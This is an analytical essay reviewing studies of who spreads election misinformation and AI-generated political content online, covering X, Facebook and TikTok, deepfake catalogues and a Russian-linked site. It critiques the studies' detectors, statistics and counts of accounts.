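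The result is informative but limited. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and the interval does not quite exclude an effect that large, although Clinton would also have needed to win other states. The study did not randomly assign people to see Russian posts. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many of them as Democrats or independents, so the estimates depend heavily on people who were going to vote for Trump anyway. The result could have been different if the same posts had gone to undecided voters. The study also does not cover other platforms or the hacking of political opponents. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked.

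### From shares to harm

These counts of shares don't measure belief. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, found that a headline's truth had little effect on whether people would share it, but a large effect on whether they thought it was accurate. *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, describes a study of more than 35 million public Facebook posts in which users had shared 75% of the news links without opening them.

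Public sharing also overstates how much fake news people read. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) cites Facebook data in which fake-news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links shared publicly at least 100 times, but 2.5% of clicks in a representative sample.

Lists of untrustworthy sites miss misleading uses of accurate reporting. People can use a true report of one case of ballot fraud, for example, to support a false claim that fraud decided an election. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that, among articles from the same reliable outlets, those popular with people who also shared fake news were more likely to contain narratives found in misinformation.

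Content that the lists miss may do more harm than the content they catch. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied Facebook content about COVID-19 vaccines. Unflagged content that encouraged vaccine scepticism had 46 times the impact of posts that fact-checkers had flagged, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. The unflagged content was less persuasive, but far more people saw it (MIT Sloan, 2024). If the same is true of elections, supersharers account for 80% of only a small part of the problem.

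Counts of links also miss false claims that politicians make without linking to anything, such as in a president's tweet. Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, instead scored 816 public figures and organisations on how often the fact-checkers at PolitiFact had found their statements false. Users who followed those with worse records also tended to share lower-quality news. Counting politicians' own claims could make misinformation look even more concentrated, though in people whom platforms are reluctant to ban. Misinformation would probably look more diffuse if the counts included misleading uses of mainstream news, because so many people read and share mainstream news.

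Heavy exposure may do harm even if it changes few votes. Budak and colleagues argue that average exposure is low but that the risk of real-world harm is greatest among the few who consume the most. On Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) found that the more often users had seen an election rumour in 2024, the more likely they were to have reshared it, with no sign of levelling off. Repetition may be the cause, but people who see a rumour often have probably chosen to follow more of the accounts that spread it. Someone who would have voted Republican anyway can still come to believe that an election was stolen and threaten the officials who ran it. A survey of 1,496 people about their opinions and votes would be very unlikely to detect such cases.

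## AI-generated images and text on X before the 2024 US election

The Twitter studies could count fake news because a link shows which site a story came from. An AI-generated image has no such link, so researchers have to judge it by how it looks, and only software can do that for millions of posts. Chen and colleagues tried this for the 2024 presidential race, using an existing collection of posts that matched keywords about politicians, events and issues. The collection held 24.7 million posts and about 2.5 million images from the three months to 30 September.

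The study exists in two versions. The first, from February 2025, covers text and images, and the figures below come from it unless noted. The second, *Synthetic Politics* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, May 2025), covers only images. It repeats the 12% and 10% figures for them and adds an analysis of how people replied. Chen and colleagues published this second version at an academic conference on social media, so the text results (1.4% AI-generated, with 3% of users sharing 80% of the AI-generated text) appear only in the earlier draft.

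### How the software decided

The team sent each image to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether it was AI-generated. These answers don't include a measure of the model's confidence, so nobody can redo the count with a stricter threshold.

The researchers first tested GPT-4o on 2,400 images, half of them AI-generated, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.96. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that really are AI-generated) and recall (the share of AI-generated images that the detector flags). The AI-generated images were fake profile faces from Twitter, pictures from a Reddit forum for the image generator DALL-E, and pictures from the website of its rival Midjourney, while the rest were a random sample of ordinary web images. The test provides little evidence of how GPT-4o handles the screenshots, cartoons, campaign graphics and badly edited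 photographs that are common in election posts.

Other detectors have done poorly on real political material. *Fit for Purpose?* tested a range of them on verified political deepfakes that had circulated since 2018. No academic or government tool reached an AUC of 75%, where AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher fakeness score than a random genuine item, and guessing gets 50%. Commercial tools and paid models like GPT-4o did better, but they often labelled fakes as genuine.

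GPT-4o also gave no usable answer for 9.5% of the election images, about 234,000. Content moderation blocked some, and the model returned refusals for others, probably because they were sensitive. The study excludes all of these images. If people were posting violent or sexual fakes of the candidates, many of those fakes are probably among the excluded images.

For text, the team built their own detector. They took 15,000 human-written tweets about the 2020 election, from before ChatGPT existed, and had four AI models write a matching tweet for each, on the same topic and in the style of a Twitter user. They then trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, to tell the two apart. It also reached an F1 of 0.96. But all its human examples were from 2020, so they included nothing about the events of 2024.

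The detector also can only label each post as human or AI, although many people write a draft and have a chatbot tidy it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) handles this better by scoring how much AI assistance a candidate's text shows. The score is very rarely exactly zero, so the number of people counted as sharing AI text depends heavily on the threshold the researcher chooses.

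The detectors flagged 12.3% of the images and 1.4% of the text posts as AI-generated. Chen and colleagues describe AI images as ten times more prevalent than AI text, which is true of the rates. But there were slightly more AI text posts (about 339,000) than AI images (about 275,000), because there was far more text overall.

### Images are more concentrated than text

AI images are more concentrated than AI text when both are measured with the same denominator. Chen and colleagues conclude the opposite by comparing the 3% for text with the 10% for images, which have different denominators.

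As with the images, the 3% cannot be a share of the 170,980 accounts that posted AI text, which would be only about 5,100 accounts. The other 20% of the AI text amounts to 68,000 posts. Since each of the 170,980 accounts posted at least once, at most 68,000 of them can lie outside the group that posted the 80%, so that group must contain at least 103,000 accounts. That is 3.3% of all 3.1 million accounts, which rounds to the published 3%.

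The table compares these figures with the 2016 fake-news result from Grinberg and colleagues. Everyone in the 2024 data had posted about the election, so the fairest comparison is with the roughly 3,800 people in the 2016 panel who shared any political link, not the whole panel.

| | AI images, 2024 | AI text, 2024 | Fake-news links, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that shared 80% of it | about 38,000 | at least 103,000 | 16 |
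| As a share of accounts that posted about politics | 1.2% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| As a share of accounts that shared any of it | 43% | 60% | 7% |

AI images were more concentrated than AI text on both measures. The study's figure for text was 3%, mainly because AI text was rare. Only 5.5% of the accounts that posted text posted any AI text, while 23% of those that posted images posted an AI image.

Chen and colleagues are right that AI content is less skewed than fake news, but the gap in the middle row is only about threefold for images and eightfold for text. The populations also differ, since the 2016 panel contained only registered voters, while the 2024 data include foreigners, organisations and bots.

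An account did not have to post much to be in the top group. The 103,000 accounts in it averaged fewer than three AI posts each over three months, and those in the image group averaged about six. Some accounts posted far more, but the totals limit how large their share can be. Each of the 170,980 accounts posted at least one AI text, and these first posts make up about half of the 339,000 texts. A handful of accounts therefore cannot have posted more than about half of the AI text. For images, the maximum is 68%. Banning a few accounts could not have removed 80% of either, whereas banning 16 accounts could have removed 80% of the fake-news links in the 2016 panel.

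All of this assumes that the detectors were right.

### What a 4% error rate does

Suppose that GPT-4o catches 96% of the AI-generated election images and wrongly flags 4% of the others. Nobody has measured either rate on this material, but those rates would produce an F1 of 0.96 on a test set that is half AI-generated. If a fraction q of the election images is really AI-generated, the fraction flagged is

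0.96q + 0.04(1 − q)

Setting this equal to the observed 12.3% gives a q of about 9%. So out of every 1,000 images, about 90 are AI-generated, and the detector flags 87 of them. It also flags 36 of the other 910, so about 30% of the 123 flagged images are false positives.

A detector can therefore be right 96% of the time and be wrong about nearly a third of the images it flags, because there are ten times as many ordinary images as AI-generated ones. That share depends mostly on the false-positive rate. If the rate were 1%, only about 7% of the flagged images would be false. Missed fakes affect the share less. If GPT-4o caught only 70% of the AI images and still wrongly flagged 4% of the ordinary ones, 28% of the flagged images would be false, and the true prevalence would be close to 13%.

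The text results are much more sensitive to detector error. The text detector flagged only 1.37% of posts in total, so it can't have wrongly flagged 4% of the human ones. But a false-positive rate of 1% would mean that nearly three quarters of the flagged texts were human and that the true prevalence was 0.4%. The share of AI text also hardly changed from day to day, while the share of AI images varied. Steady use of AI could explain this, but so could a constant error rate across a large number of human posts.

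These errors also change who appears to be responsible. At a 4% false-positive rate, someone who posts a single genuine image has a 4% chance of being counted as an AI-image sharer. After 17 genuine images the chance is one half, and after 100 it is 98%. Someone who posts 500 real photographs will have about 20 of them labelled as AI-generated. If errors fall at random, the list of the heaviest AI-image sharers will therefore partly reflect who posts the most images.

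The same errors also add many people with a single falsely flagged post to the bottom of the list. With a 1% false-positive rate for text, only about 92,000 of the flagged posts would really be AI-generated, so at least 78,000 of the 170,980 supposed AI-text sharers would never have posted any. The upper limit of one half would no longer hold either, because it assumes that all 170,980 posted at least one AI-generated text. Real AI text could be far more concentrated than it appears in the count, and its apparently widespread use might be mostly due to false positives.

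Systematic mistakes would have a different effect. If GPT-4o tends to mistake glossy digital art for AI output, it could flag nearly everything posted by an illustrator who draws the candidates by hand. Manually checking a few hundred flagged images would have helped with most of these problems, although people are not very good at spotting AI images either.

### How unequal is ordinary image posting?

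Chen and colleagues did not check whether AI images are more concentrated than ordinary ones, though they had over two million ordinary images to compare them with. Even a perfect detector would not answer that question without the comparison.

The averages allow a rough estimate of how concentrated AI-generated images would be if they were spread at random among all images. The 379,025 accounts with usable images posted 5.9 each on average. If image posting followed a Pareto distribution with a minimum of one image, that average would need an exponent a of about 1.2, and the busiest 10% of accounts would have posted 68% of all the images. If one image in eight were AI-generated at random, many accounts would have none because they post so little, and the 10% of image posters with the most AI images would have roughly 74% of them. The study found that the top 10% had 80%.

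The real distribution surely doesn't fit a Pareto curve exactly, so the 74% could be far off. But it suggests that most of the concentration in AI images may arise because some accounts post many more pictures of any kind than others. The first version of the study profiles the most influential accounts, and that profile is better evidence that some accounts specialise in AI.

### The 128 and the 175

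Chen and colleagues wanted accounts with enough posts to study and at least some audience, so they dropped those with fewer than five posts of the relevant kind and those whose AI posts had never been retweeted. This removed 85% of the AI-image sharers and 90% of the AI-text sharers. They defined superspreaders as the top 1% of the remaining accounts by h-index. Two of the researchers read the superspreaders' profiles and coded their politics, with a third to settle any disagreements.

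| | Image superspreaders | Text superspreaders |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 64 | 77 |
| Left-leaning | 24 | 74 |
| No clear leaning | 40 | 14 |
| Already suspended by X | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 128 | 175 |

The abstract of the first version describes superspreaders as more likely to lean right. Among image superspreaders, right-leaning accounts outnumber left-leaning ones by nearly three to one, but among text superspreaders the two are tied. The researchers coded political leaning only for superspreaders, so they had no comparison group. Popular accounts that posted ordinary political pictures on X in 2024 may have leaned right just as much.

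Scattered errors could also produce a superspreader. If each of the news junkie's 500 photographs gets at least 20 retweets, the 20 false flags are enough for an h-index of 20. The study's AI score can be used to check for this. It is the share of an account's posts that the detector flagged, counting only posts with a picture when the score is for images. An account that owes its rank to errors should have a score near the error rate, about 4%, while a small account with one false flag in five posts has a score of 20%. So if all the flags were errors, superspreaders would tend to have lower AI scores than the rest.

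The superspreaders in both groups had higher scores. A fair number of the image superspreaders had very high scores, meaning that AI images made up much or most of what they posted. Random errors can't explain that, so at least some of the 128 are real specialists. The evidence is weaker for text, where most scores were between 0 and 0.2. Among accounts that posted both AI images and AI text, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.20, and Chen and colleagues conclude that few people actively shared both.

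Of the image superspreaders, 82.8% (106 accounts) paid for X Premium, the subscription that comes with a blue tick, compared with 34.5% of the text sharers who weren't superspreaders. X gives subscribers priority in replies and searches, which should bring them more retweets and so a higher h-index. They would therefore rank higher even if they posted the same pictures as everyone else, so the gap may not be a sign that committed propagandists are willing to pay. The payments themselves may be more useful for defence, because X can check whether the same card pays for ten of the accounts, which outside researchers can't.

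The superspreaders also looked more automated. Chen and colleagues used Botometer, a program that estimates from an account's past activity how likely it is to be a bot, from 0 to 1. They treat scores above 0.5 as bot-like. Superspreaders' scores clustered around 0.2 and 0.6, most visibly in the image group, and the researchers suggest that the cluster around 0.6 might be coordinated bots that specialise in AI images.

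These scores are weak support for that conclusion. Botometer depends on a data feed that Twitter closed in 2023, so it could score only accounts created before May of that year. It covered 99 of the 128 image superspreaders. The missing 29 are the newest, and any accounts set up for the election would most likely be among them. The scores for the other 99 probably reflect how they behaved more than a year before they posted these images. A high score means only that an account resembles known bots, and Chen and colleagues report no manual checks like those that Baribi-Bartov and colleagues made on the 2020 supersharers.

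### Who runs the accounts?

Chen and colleagues do not investigate who controls the accounts, and they leave coordination between superspreaders to future work. The 128 superspreader accounts could belong to 128 separate enthusiasts, or to 90 enthusiasts and one company that runs the other 38. In the second case the company would be the obvious target, but the published figures would not reveal it.

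*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) had the same difficulty with different material. It identified a number of accounts that appeared to support Reform UK and created and shared large amounts of AI-generated disinformation, some of it impersonating the then prime minister and the mayor of London. Some of the accounts behind partisan content hid or disguised their identity. According to the report, teams probably made at least some of this material for money, with no political aim. If so, an account's political leaning is a poor guide to who runs it. A team that earns money from clicks may run a right-wing account because right-wing pictures are attracting clicks that month, and cutting off its income could work better than a ban.

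### Happy replies and the problem of deception

In the May 2025 version, Chen and colleagues compared replies to the superspreaders' AI images with replies to the same accounts' other images, and found the replies to the AI images more positive and less toxic. Comparing posts within each group is sensible because the followers are largely the same people.

The most likely explanation is that followers enjoy these pictures. Many AI images of the 2024 campaign were heroic portraits or jokes that nobody would take for photographs. Alex Mahadevan, director of the media literacy programme MediaWise, called the result propaganda that is "not designed to deceive the viewer", as quoted in Index on Censorship's *Memes the new frontier of American propaganda* (2025). The article's main example is an AI picture that Donald Trump posted on X in August 2024, showing Kamala Harris as a communist dictator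 addressing a rally in Chicago. Trump's supporters filled the replies with their own AI pictures of Harris in Soviet dress or with Stalin. Trump's picture would be only one of many in a count of images, but it presumably had far more views than the rest, and it also prompted others to join in.

Friendly replies don't rule out deception, though. At about the time the data end, a picture spread of a crying child holding a puppy in a boat, supposedly a survivor of Hurricane Helene but probably AI-generated. OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024) reports that some posts of it on X got millions of views, and many of the people who responded emotionally were Republicans eager to criticise the Biden administration's handling of the disaster. Software that measures tone would find plenty of sympathy in replies like these, from people who may have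 believed the picture was real. The study did not measure whether anyone believed an image, or changed a view or a vote because of it.

The 80% figures also don't account for views, which can be extremely uneven. *The spread of synthetic media on X* (2024) found 556 posts with AI-generated images or videos that X's users had annotated in the ten months to September 2023. Together they had over 1.5 billion views, an average of about 2.7 million each. Users mostly annotate posts that are already popular, so these posts are not typical, but a few hundred like them could easily have more views than all 275,000 images in the election data. Such posts need not come from superspreaders, since AI posts that users flag as misleading tend to come from smaller accounts than other flagged posts do.

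The data also stop five weeks before election day. False claims about voting and counting tend to peak around the vote, when a forged picture of a ballot box would do the most damage and there would be the least time to correct it. Concentration could have fallen in those last weeks if more ordinary people began posting AI-generated content, or risen if a few operators had saved their best material for the end.

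The findings from X may not hold on other platforms. *The Meme Is the Message* analysed 239,526 Instagram images from the same election and found that whether an image was a meme predicted engagement better than whether it was AI-generated, although AI-generated memes did especially well. If format matters that much, people can compete with AI-generated images for engagement by adding captions to old photographs.

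*Seeing is believing* (2025) used dummy accounts on several platforms to follow prominent left-wing or right-wing users in Belgium, France, the UK and the US, and collected the misleading pictures and videos that appeared in the dummy accounts' feeds. AI-generated material was the majority only in the US. In the other three countries, cropped, edited or mislabelled images and videos were more common, so removing every AI picture from those feeds would have left most of the visual misinformation in place.

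## Flagged posts, election deepfakes and automated TikTok accounts

Chen and colleagues started from every post that matched their keywords, popular or not. Three other counts started from material that had already attracted attention: posts that users of X flagged, deepfakes that journalists reported, and videos that TikTok recommended. Their findings about who is responsible differ, largely because the researchers used such different sources.

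### Posts that users flagged

Community Notes lets X users attach a correction to a misleading post. The note becomes public only if raters with differing perspectives find it helpful. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected the 82,076 posts that received such a note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used Gemma 3, a Google language model, to check each note (not the post itself) for whether its writer had identified AI-generated content. The writers had done so for 6,024 posts, or 7.3% of the total, according to this classification.

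| | AI-generated | Other flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Average followers of the account | 596,000 | 882,000 |
| Average age of the account | 6.9 years | 8.3 years |
| Flagged posts per author | 1.44 | 2.43 |
| Average impressions per post | 2.8 million | 2.0 million |
| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| Low harmfulness | 38.1% | 27.6% |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |

The AI-generated posts came from smaller accounts, though an account with 600,000 followers still has a large audience. A few very large accounts inflate both averages. The averages are also taken over posts rather than accounts, so an account with 50 million followers and 20 flagged posts counts 20 times.

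AI-generated posts also spread further. They got 40% more impressions (appearances on someone's screen), 48% more likes and 17% more reposts. To separate the effect of AI from other differences, Drolsbach and colleagues fitted a regression for each measure. For reposts it has the form

log(expected reposts) = b × AI + other factors

where AI is 1 for an AI-generated post and 0 otherwise, and the other factors include follower count, topic, tone and whether the post has a picture. They estimated b at 0.148. Since e^0.148 is 1.16, an AI-generated post got about 16% more reposts than an otherwise similar flagged post. The figures for likes and impressions were 19% and 12%.

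Some of this extra reach may come from how posts get into the data. Celebrities have large audiences, so their false posts can attract a note even when they spread less than the celebrity's posts normally do. A false post from an unknown account usually attracts a note only after it has spread widely, so the ones that don't spread are usually missing from the data. This makes small accounts look better at spreading posts than they are, and AI posts come disproportionately from smaller accounts. Including follower count in the regression can't correct for the missing posts.

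The ratings of believability and harm also need care, because they came from Gemma 3 rather than X users, and the model's instructions described every post as misleading. Three human coders compared pairs of posts that the model had rated high and low, and agreed with it 83% of the time on believability and 98% on harm. A bigger problem is that a post counts as AI-generated only if the note's writer recognised it as such, which is easiest with bad fakes. A perfect fake would probably count as ordinary misinformation or get no note at all. The averages also don't show how many posts were especially harmful. Gemma 3 rated about 5% of the posts in each group as highly harmful, or roughly 280 of the AI-generated ones.

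The 6,024 flagged AI-generated posts came from about 4,200 accounts, at an average of 1.44 posts each. If X had banned each account as soon as its first AI-generated post received a note, it would have prevented at most about 1,800 of them (31%), because the other 69% were each account's first. Banning accounts for any flagged post, AI-generated or not, might have prevented more, since some of these accounts had probably posted other kinds of misinformation before.

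AI-generated posts are rare, and rarity alone lowers the number per author, so the gap between 1.44 and 2.43 does not show that AI-generated misinformation is less concentrated than the ordinary kind. Someone with ten flagged posts, each with a 7% chance of being AI-generated, will most likely have one AI-generated post or none. If they have one, they count as a one-off author of AI content despite being a prolific author of misinformation.

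These results are compatible with the finding that a minority of accounts share most AI images. Chen and colleagues measured volume, while Drolsbach and colleagues looked at where the notorious posts came from. A few accounts could easily post most of the images while the rare ones that reach millions come from thousands of different people. In that case, a platform that watched only its known superspreaders would remove many images but miss many of the most widely seen ones.

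### A catalogue of 78 deepfakes

The magazine WIRED kept a public list of uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries on the list. They judged whether the makers of each one meant to deceive and, if so, what a similar fake would have cost without AI.

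The analysis found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Many were campaign materials, such as a speech that a candidate openly used AI to translate. A Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his voice to read out, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid reprisals from the government. Some entries were wrong answers that chatbots gave voters, which aren't deepfakes in the usual sense. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 political deceptions.

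Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making each deceptive item without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor, would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. In the most famous case, New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. The call was a fixed recording, so an impressionist could have made it. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which cheap fakes (misleading media made without AI) turned up seven times as often as AI-generated content in the 2024 US election.

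The cost argument is convincing for a single item. Money clearly wasn't what had stopped people, although the argument leaves out the difficulty of finding an impressionist willing to impersonate the president in an illegal robocall. Many creators may have a different reason to avoid deception. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that influencers and political consultants make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, to limit legal and reputational risks. If so, deceptive fakes should come disproportionately from people with no reputation to lose, such as anonymous accounts and foreign operators.

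The catalogue provides very little evidence about concentration because it counts incidents. The Biden robocall is one entry, regardless of how many calls were made. Five thousand near-identical posts from one network could also be one entry, if a journalist heard about them at all. Journalists have little reason to report the fortieth fake from the same account, so the list will make misuse look more diffuse than it is. The top actor's share of entries would mostly reflect which incidents editors found new enough to cover.

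Nor does its length show how many fakes there were. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have many missing entries, but point out that another list, from the German Marshall Fund, has a similar number (133, over a slightly longer period). Two lists of similar length can contain quite different incidents, though. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals turn up in both, and the same method would work here:

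total incidents ≈ (78 × 133) / incidents on both lists

The total would be about 170 if the two lists had 60 incidents in common, and about 1,000 if they had ten. Even the higher figure would probably be too low, since the most famous fakes are likely to be on both lists. On X alone, users flagged about 2,300 AI-generated posts about politics in two years, although many may have shared the same few fakes.

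### 354 accounts from a trained feed

In a study by the research group AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) looked for what they call agentic AI accounts, which use AI tools to make large numbers of videos with little human work and see which ones catch on. The researchers set up a new TikTok account and watched a few dozen AI-generated videos. They then scrolled through its feed in three two-hour sessions, watching AI videos to the end and skipping everything else within five seconds, so that TikTok recommended more and more AI content. They checked 354 of the accounts they found this way every day from 13 August to 13 September 2025.

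This method finds such accounts efficiently, but it can't show what share of TikTok they make up. Every account in the sample posts AI content because the researchers looked for accounts that do. The sample also depends on what TikTok recommends to a user in Italy who appears very interested in AI videos.

The headline figures are easy to misread. AI Forensics' project web page, *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), mentions a month of analysis and then gives totals of over 43,000 posts and 4.5 billion views. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *AI-Generated Harmful Content Spreads Widely on TikTok* (2025), combined these into 4.5 billion views "in one month".

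The full report's executive summary dates all 43,798 posts to that month, but its results section puts only 9,898 of them there. The second figure must be right, because only 205 accounts showed any new posts and the tenth busiest posted 104 videos. Even if every account below the top ten had matched that, the total would have been about 22,000, well short of 43,798.

The views almost certainly built up over a longer period too. The ten most-watched accounts got 346 million views in the month, and the tenth got 14 million of those. For the total to reach 4.5 billion, the other 344 accounts would have needed an average of 12 million each, but 123 of the 354 posted nothing.

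None of the ten accounts that posted most was among the ten most watched, and the correlation between posts and views was only 0.20. The ten busiest accounts made 18% of the month's posts, but the report's averages suggest that those posts got about 34 million views, a tenth of what the ten most-watched accounts got. Banning the busiest accounts would therefore have had little effect on what people saw.

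Most of the popular videos had nothing to do with politics. The biggest accounts posted toddlers, animals and clickbait stories, and almost a third of all the accounts posted sexualised images of women or girls. One political account, realscarytok, made fake news reports, some with the logos of real broadcasters, and had 85 million views on 1,333 videos. Another, nocturnal_ai, mixed anti-immigrant videos with clips for and against candidates in Poland's 2025 election, and had 8 million views on 109 videos. More than half of the AI posts in the sample had no label or disclosure, and TikTok had labelled only 1.4%.

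Producing thousands of videos has very different economics from producing a single deepfake. Stanusch and colleagues estimated that 10,289 of the videos cost a total of $8,100 to $25,800 to generate, or about $0.80 to $2.50 each. At $100 each, a low rate for an editor or actor, they would have cost over a million dollars. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a person who wants one fake hardly needs AI, but someone who wants to try thousands of videos and see which become popular could not afford to do it without AI.

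### How many operators?

Stanusch and colleagues mostly counted accounts, and some operators ran several. Realscarytok, for example, also posted through two other accounts. But similar videos don't prove common control. Websites such as Yapper.so sell ready-made prompts for "viral" videos, so a hundred unconnected customers can all post nearly the same thing. A shared template may therefore be better evidence of a common supplier than of a common operator.

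Sometimes one person runs just one account. According to the Californian broadcaster KQED, a 22-year-old medical student in India created Emily Hart, a Trump-supporting blonde with thousands of Instagram followers. The student used AI to bait conservative men into engaging with the account. If hundreds of people did the same, misuse would be spread across many actors, as early forecasts predicted.

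The number of operators behind the pro-Trump avatars on TikTok is harder to judge. A New York Times report, republished by The Star as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), found 304 accounts with AI-generated people who praised Trump or attacked the left. Several clusters shared characters, captions and sound effects. At least 13 accounts had the same ungrammatical sentence in their profiles, and some followed each other. The clusters make 304 separate operators very unlikely, but one contractor with several templates would explain them about as well as a dozen spammers who copy whatever works.

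TikTok reviewed the accounts and reported "zero indication of covert influence operations", concluding that they were spammers seeking engagement. That finding about motive doesn't establish how many spammers there were. TikTok can presumably see which accounts share a phone or an internet connection, so it is much better placed than a newspaper to count them. Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found a similar left-leaning network, though the Times had set out to track pro-Trump posts.

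Contractors make it even harder to count the actors. Doublespeed, which runs farms of smartphones that post as synthetic influencers, advertises that one person can now do the work of a 30-person team. Its co-founder told the Times that it turns down political campaigns but that many other companies accept them. A contractor with 20 political clients would count as one operator by some definitions and 20 by others, but defenders would probably do better to target the contractor than its clients.

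A network aimed at Canada looks more like the work of a single operator. Bridgman, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Stolen Faces*, traced 257 TikTok and 36 Instagram accounts that took footage of real influencers, gave them AI voices and altered their lip movements to match new scripts. Most of the videos were about Canada, mainly its trade war with the United States. The same stolen clip of one influencer appeared with a script about Canada's economic collapse and another about its bright future without the US. The accounts shared formats, titles, captions and even typos, which unrelated customers of the same video tool would be unlikely to have in common. Their posting hours don't fit North American time zones, and activity dropped during the night in East and Southeast Asia. Bridgman and colleagues consider it almost certain that someone outside North America runs the network, but don't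 know who or why.

Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, these 293 accounts posted 3,201 videos, an average of 11 each, and got 22.1 million plays. By the end, 157 of them were active and together posted 108 videos a day. None of them would stand out in a ranking of accounts by number of posts. Plays were more concentrated by story. A fabricated "48-hour ultimatum" from Trump got 5.1 million, or 23% of the total. However, the most-watched account in the AI Forensics sample got over four times as many views in one month as this whole network did in three.

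DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* describes at least 25 fake accounts that promoted a protest against the Moldovan government on 25 March 2026. Most of them used the same or nearly the same profile picture, which showed Moldova's coat of arms. "Seeder" accounts posted AI-generated videos of angry crowds, other accounts amplified them, and well-known local influencers reshared or imitated the calls to protest.

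All the accounts together had about 26.3 million engagements, such as likes and comments, and three influencers accounted for 23.6 million of them, or 90%. These totals include posts unrelated to the protest, which did not take place on 25 March. The influencers had already expressed pro-Russian and anti-EU views, so they may have joined the campaign knowingly or simply liked what they saw. DFRLab does not name an operator, but it found a newer account, mainly in Russian and with a different visual style, that got over 140,000 views in a week and may have been a separate effort. So there could have been one operator, two, or one plus several willing volunteers.

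### Attention to ordinary political videos

Attention on TikTok is normally uneven, which makes it less striking that three accounts had 90% of the engagement. In *Political supply on TikTok*, a presentation hosted by the European University Institute (EUI), Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues (2025) studied 3.6 billion posts from US users between October 2024 and October 2025. They found that attention was extremely concentrated on a small elite of producers, and they call political TikTok an "attention oligopoly".

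Their data avoid the main weakness of the three counts above, since a video did not need to be flagged, reported or recommended to be included. The method comes from *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025), whose researchers worked out how TikTok assigns an ID number to each post. In theory there are 4.3 billion possible IDs for every second, but TikTok's numbering allows only about 400,000 of them, so a program can try them all and see which ones lead to a video.

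Guinaudeau and colleagues identified political posts using TikTok's own topic labels, which they consider imperfect but good enough. One of the labels covers "street interviews and social experiments", so the sample probably includes some pranks. Political posts were 1% of the content and 3% of views, so the average political video got about three times as many views as the average video. Production of political videos was also more concentrated than video production in general.

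This makes it hard to treat concentrated views as peculiar to AI content. If a few accounts get most of the views for political videos of every kind, a few AI accounts will probably get most of the views for AI-generated ones. Researchers could check whether AI adds to this concentration by identifying the AI-generated political videos in such a sample and comparing them with the rest.

According to the same presentation, follower counts on TikTok reflect attention but don't drive it, which helps explain how the new Russian-language account in Moldova found an audience within a week. Still, an operator without an audience can save a lot of effort by getting the attention of someone who has one. The Moldovan seeders, for example, tagged local influencers in their first posts about the protest. In the US, according to The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026), Trump used his own Truth Social account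 to post a video in which an AI avatar made unfounded corruption allegations against California's governor.

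## Russian website networks before and after they adopted AI

The operators of the TikTok accounts were already using AI when researchers found them, so nobody could compare their output before and after they adopted it. That comparison is possible for DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, because it switched to AI on a known date. The comparison can help show whether AI brings in new actors or makes existing ones more productive.

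### DC Weekly

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything the site had published, shortly before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year. (Their paper, *Generative Propaganda*, has the same title as the paper about influencers and consultants cited earlier.)

Until 20 September, the site copied its articles almost word for word from a few outlets, mainly the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. After that, it used a language model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes. One article included a credit to OpenAI's GPT-3, and others included mentions of instructions to favour Republicans or to be cynical about NATO. The model also scored possible source articles for importance, presumably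 to help the operators choose which to use.

After DC Weekly adopted AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before those months as their baseline.

The increase is a little surprising, because copying an article costs even less than having AI rewrite it. The cost formula from Goldstein and colleagues doesn't explain it, since the formula compares AI with human writers, whom DC Weekly hardly needed. A more likely explanation is that AI let the operators use more source articles. Copying works only if an article already has the right slant, but a model can add the slant to almost anything. Rewriting also hid the plagiarism, since searching for a sentence no longer led to the original.

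To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics. If p_i is the share of the article on topic i, its entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

The measure is zero for an article on a single topic and higher for an even mixture of topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which Wack and colleagues interpret as more diverse coverage. But the average measures how mixed each article is, not how varied the site's coverage is, so a site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score zero.

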